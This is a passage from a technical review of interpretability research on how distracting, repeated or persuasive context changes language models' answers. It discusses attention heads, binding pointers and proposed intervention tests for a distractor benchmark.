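Other tokens also take some of the weight. According to *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), if scores stay within fixed limits, no head can keep nearly all its weight on one token as the text grows. This doesn't have to affect the output if the head takes nothing from the irrelevant tokens, because a later rescaling step can restore the strength of what remains. That may be why neutral filler did little harm in Liu's experiments with secret codes, while competing codes did a lot. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve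 In-Context?* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to multiply every score by a constant times log N, where N measures the amount of text. A gap between two scores then gives the higher-scoring token an advantage that grows as a power of N, so it can increase as fast as the number of distractors.

*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) models distractors as clusters of near-duplicates with similar scores. In the extreme case, the near-duplicates are exact copies, and ten of them have ten times the weight of one. Ten unrelated distractors have the same total weight on average, but they are more likely to include one with an unusually high score. If scores follow a bell curve, as the paper assumes, ten different distractors will usually take more attention than ten copies of one, although copies of a high-scoring distractor can take even more.

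### Repeating one claim up to 1,000 times

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* is the source of the earlier proof that the effect of repeating a block of text levels off. The paper's prompts contain a question, one claim repeated N times, and a cue for the answer. In one prompt, the question is how many months Joseph Melville Broughton served as a US senator, the claim is "'Five' is true", and the cue is "Answer:". The proof tracks how the model's internal state at the end of the prompt changes as N grows.

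1. The models in question encode position by rotating vectors. The score between two tokens therefore rises and falls with the distance between them, but stays within fixed limits.
2. In the first layer, the copies of the claim differ only in position. Over more and more copies, the average weight of a copy (before the weights are scaled to sum to one) settles at a fixed value, c. The average information the head takes from a copy, C, settles too.
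3. If the rest of the prompt contributes weight q and information Q, the head's output is (Q + NC)/(q + Nc). As N grows, this approaches C/c.
4. The feed-forward blocks turn nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, so the output of the whole first layer settles.
5. Late copies of the claim end up with nearly identical vectors. The second layer therefore receives the same kind of repeating input as the first, and the argument carries through every layer to the final probabilities.

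The proof assumes an infinite context window, exact copies, internal values that stay within bounds, and no information about position other than the rotation.

The model's preference can level off in favor of the repeated answer, so levelling off doesn't make the model immune to repetition. The paper also describes the limit as dependent on the question, which fits badly with the third step. The question is part of Q and q, whose influence disappears as N grows, first in one layer and then in all of them. Under the proof's assumptions, the limit therefore depends only on the repeated block and the last token of the prompt. With endless copies of "Marrow owns a boat", the sentence about Tarn's repair would also lose its influence. Real contexts may end long before that point, so the model might keep its answer after 1,000 copies but not after a million.

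The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three main sets of questions. By the loosest of three criteria, at least 87% of a model's layers had settled after 1,000 repetitions. By the strictest, the figure ranged from 34% to 95%, depending on the model and the questions. The earlier average of 80% to 86% for predicting answer changes from the estimated limits hides differences between models. These are the figures at 1,000 repetitions:

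| Change | Average of six models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer to another | 86.1% | 71.8% | 90.7% |
| Right to wrong | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.9% |
| Wrong to right | 82.2% | 74.6% | 98.8% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The estimate uses internal states from a run that already contains hundreds of copies, so it doesn't forecast the answer from a short prompt. The paper also gives F1 scores, which ignore correct predictions of "no change". Comparing them with the accuracy shows that such predictions made up less than a tenth of the cases in five of the six models. Either few answers stayed the same or the method missed most of those that did. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can identify answers that repetition will never change.

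In these tests, repetition also competes with the answer the model already prefers, whereas in distractor injection it competes with a true statement in the context. The senator prompt doesn't give the real number of months, so a model that doesn't answer "Five" may be relying on a firmly memorized fact or a strong prior preference.

### Favoring any word that has appeared

Niu and colleagues use the term contextual entrainment for a model's tendency to favor any token that has appeared in its context. They found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Even a single random word in the context, such as "Promotion", became a more likely answer to an unrelated question. Such words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. These could rise 10- to 100-fold, but most of the words remained unlikely answers. False statements in the context had a larger effect than true ones.

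To find the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers gave each head an on-off switch. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the distractor while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, training turned off 36 of the 1,024 heads. The table shows the results on questions that weren't used in training the switches.

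| Condition | Correct logit minus distractor logit | Average rank of distractor |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on, no added context | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| All heads on, distracting context | 7.69 | 38 |
| 36 heads off, distracting context | 13.20 | 1,290 |

Turning off the heads removed most of the distractor's gain. The gap between the correct answer and the distractor ended up wider than with no added context, probably because the search was set up to maximize the gap rather than return it to normal. The correct answer ranked first in all three conditions, so entrainment changed the probabilities here without changing the answer. Turning off these heads lowered scores on arithmetic, spelling and translation by at most about 3 percentage points. The search found between 30 and 110 heads for each of 15 relations, with only some overlap between relations, so they aren't general-purpose distraction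 heads.

Entrainment alone could explain a falling frequency curve only if the bonus it gives a word grew with each mention. Tarn and Marrow both appear in the context, so a fixed bonus would raise both logits equally and leave the log-odds unchanged. Niu and colleagues didn't vary the number of mentions, but it would be easy to extend their experiment by repeating the random word 2, 5 and 10 times.

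### Losing support for the right answer

Irrelevant text can also weaken the right answer directly. *The Intrusion Pathway* reports that adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers Berlin's logit by 1.1, though the added sentence names no other capital. In five open models, the researchers looked for heads that attend to irrelevant text and give the right answer less support when that text is present. These heads write content related to the distractor, but that content barely lowers Berlin's logit. Berlin loses support mainly because the heads take less from the question. None of the 20 heads with the highest scores on this measure was among the entrainment heads, so the two effects seem to have different sources.

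In four of the models, the researchers stopped about ten of these heads from reading the context at the final position. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks. Doing the same to 20 heads recovered only 30.5%, perhaps because some of the additional heads also read useful text. Replacing the whole vector at the final position with one from a run without the distractors recovered 97.6%, but that requires knowing in advance which text to leave out.

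If sentences about Marrow have this effect, Tarn could become less likely without Marrow becoming more likely. Other wrong answers and refusals would then increase, which is another reason to count them separately. The log-odds of Tarn over Marrow would also fall, so a tester with access to the logits should report each name's logit as well as the difference between them.

### How a model connects a name with a fact

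To answer from content, a model has to bind Tarn to the Velm lighthouse and keep that connection separate from whatever the text says about Marrow. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding with lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by "Who loves pie?" Their results and earlier work suggest roughly this process:

1. As the model reads a clause, information about the people and things in it gathers at the last of them. Tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so "pie" can carry information about Ann, but "Ann" can't carry information about the pie.
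2. When the model reaches the end of the question, the vector there contains a pointer to the relevant part of the text.
3. Heads in later layers follow the pointer and bring back the answer.

The pointer can take three forms. A positional pointer specifies the second clause, a lexical pointer specifies the clause that contains "pie", and a reflexive pointer specifies the token "Ann" directly. The lexical pointer doesn't work when the answer comes before the word from the question, as in this example and in "Tarn repaired the Velm lighthouse". The model then has to use one of the other two.

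To tell the three kinds of pointer apart, the researchers ran a model on two texts and copied the vector at the final position of the second run into the first run. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. After the copy, each kind of pointer would lead the model to a different answer.

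| Content of the copied vector | Predicted answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Positional pointer to the second clause | Jam |
| Lexical pointer to the clause with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| No pointer | Tea |

The model could also have answered "pie" because the vector already contained the finished answer. The researchers ruled this out by changing the second text so that its answer was "cod", which the first text didn't mention. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later.

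Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed a mixture of all three pointers. In lists of 20 clauses, position mattered most at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many other answers came from clauses near the one the positional pointer indicated. A formula that combined the three pointers matched this model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional one became less precise.

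An imprecise positional pointer could cause the interference described earlier between similar facts. If the sentence about Tarn's repair is among ten sentences about Marrow, a pointer that misses by one or two sentences will usually land on one of those. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test this, because no name appeared in more than one clause of their lists.

Zhou found that the position stored in the question's vector is counted in facts, not names. This strengthens the case for the earlier control that packs several mentions into one sentence, because it adds mentions without adding places where the lookup can go wrong.

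In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", identifying one city takes both the name and the relation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes two directions in a model's vectors that work like the row and column of a table, one for the person and one for the relation. Changing a city's position along these directions changed how strongly the model predicted that city. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds traces of the positional and lexical pointers in the step where a head compares two tokens. The simplified head's g comes from this step.

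Models also represent two mentions of the same name differently. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studies sentences in which the first and last "France" belong to different situations, so the repetition isn't redundant. When the researchers replaced the internal state of an ambiguous "France" with one from a clearer sentence, the models tended to continue in a way that fitted the clearer sentence. Only models with more than about 400 million parameters seemed able to treat such repetition as meaningful. Larger models may therefore keep the Marrow who owns a boat somewhat separate from the Marrow who keeps tide tables, instead of storing a single running total.

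### Competition between binding and shortcuts

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* examines the pronoun test, in which a single distractor sentence causes many errors. The researchers considered three influences on the model's choice: the pronoun bound to the occupation in the text, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the occupation. In six models, they found directions in the vectors that corresponded to each influence. Copying these directions from one text to another could change the pronoun the model chose.

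In ten models, a formula combining binding, recency and stereotype matched the pronoun probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995. These scores are limited evidence for the formula because there were only three pronouns to choose from. Of the 30 formulas that kept just one influence (three for each model), 29 still scored above 0.85. Leaving out binding made little difference in most models, which suggests that recency and stereotype explain much of their behavior.

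The researchers also turned off individual heads and tested the models on 50 texts. Turning off the 11 heads that did most to retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun cut OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%. Copying the latest pronoun generally involved many heads with small effects, but turning off one of them raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46% to 90%. The two mechanisms evidently compete, at least in some models. But the texts had at most one distractor sentence, so the results don't explain why the decoder-only models in the earlier pronoun studies got worse as the number of distractors rose from one to five.

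Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, found similar competition when models recalled facts. After the sentence "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", Llama-3 gave the original language of the film *A Secret* as Japanese instead of French. The context never mentions Japanese, so the model can't have counted it. It seems to have combined the kind of answer the question needs, a language, with Honda's connection to Japan. This explanation fitted 71% of 500 new candidate answers that appeared after irrelevant context was added. Disabling key attention heads that carry information from the context could change the answer back to French. The same process might explain why naming Indonesia did about as much harm as naming its capital in Pandia and Ettinger's experiments.

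### How persuasive text reaches the answer

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced a wrong answer most of the way from the text to the output. They gave models from four families multiple-choice questions with either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option, and studied the cases where the passage changed a right answer to a wrong one. In Llama-3, the largest effect came from a single attention head in layer 17 that copies whichever option it attends to.

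The researchers restored this head's attention pattern from the neutral version, but left the information available to it unchanged. The probability of the right option rose by 42.10 percentage points on average, compared with 47.28 points when they restored the head's entire output. Redirected attention therefore accounts for most of this head's effect. Heads in earlier layers take information from key words in the passage, such as a country's name, and change the options' vectors in a way that attracts the later head's attention.

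Unlike the simplified head, which adds up mentions in the passage, this head selects among the answer options, each of which appears once in the list. In a multiple-choice version of the lighthouse test, 20 sentences about Marrow would have to take effect before this head, by making it more likely to select the option "Marrow". Sun and colleagues used passages that argue for an answer, so their results don't show whether mentions alone can do this.

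### What interventions can show that answers cannot

Two models can both answer Marrow 15% of the time at r = 10, one because Marrow's mentions take up its attention and the other because it fails to find the repair sentence. Their answers alone might not distinguish them. With an open model, a tester could run the contexts at r = 1 and r = 10, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and measure how much of the lost log-odds this restores. The recommended contexts have a fixed length, so their positions line up. This test is a recommendation that borrows steps from the studies above.

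| Change to the run at r = 10 | Meaning if the log-odds of Tarn recover |
|---|---|
| Copy only the attention weights at the final position | The extra mentions were redirecting attention |
| Copy the final vector from just before the answer lookup | The pointer to the repair sentence had become less accurate |
| Turn off heads that favor any word in the context | Copying of recently seen words was lowering the log-odds |

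Each change needs a control, such as the same change to randomly chosen heads, and the tester should also apply each change at r = 1. A change that raises the log-odds equally at both ratios makes Tarn more likely in general, so it provides no evidence about frequency.

Another test checks whether the model uses the binding at all. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a version with two entity-attribute pairs. At the question, the researchers subtract the average vector for questions about the first pair and add the average vector for questions about the second. If the model uses these vectors as labels, it should then give the other entity's attribute. They calculate the averages from half of the entities and test on the other half, so success can't depend on particular names. In a lighthouse version with two repairers, a tester could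 repeat this at every frequency ratio. If the switch worked at r = 1 but not at r = 10, the extra mentions would be interfering with the binding.

Interventions can mislead too. When a tester turns off one head, other heads sometimes compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head is unimportant. A copied vector can also put the model into a state that no real text would produce. All these methods need access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for the leading closed models.
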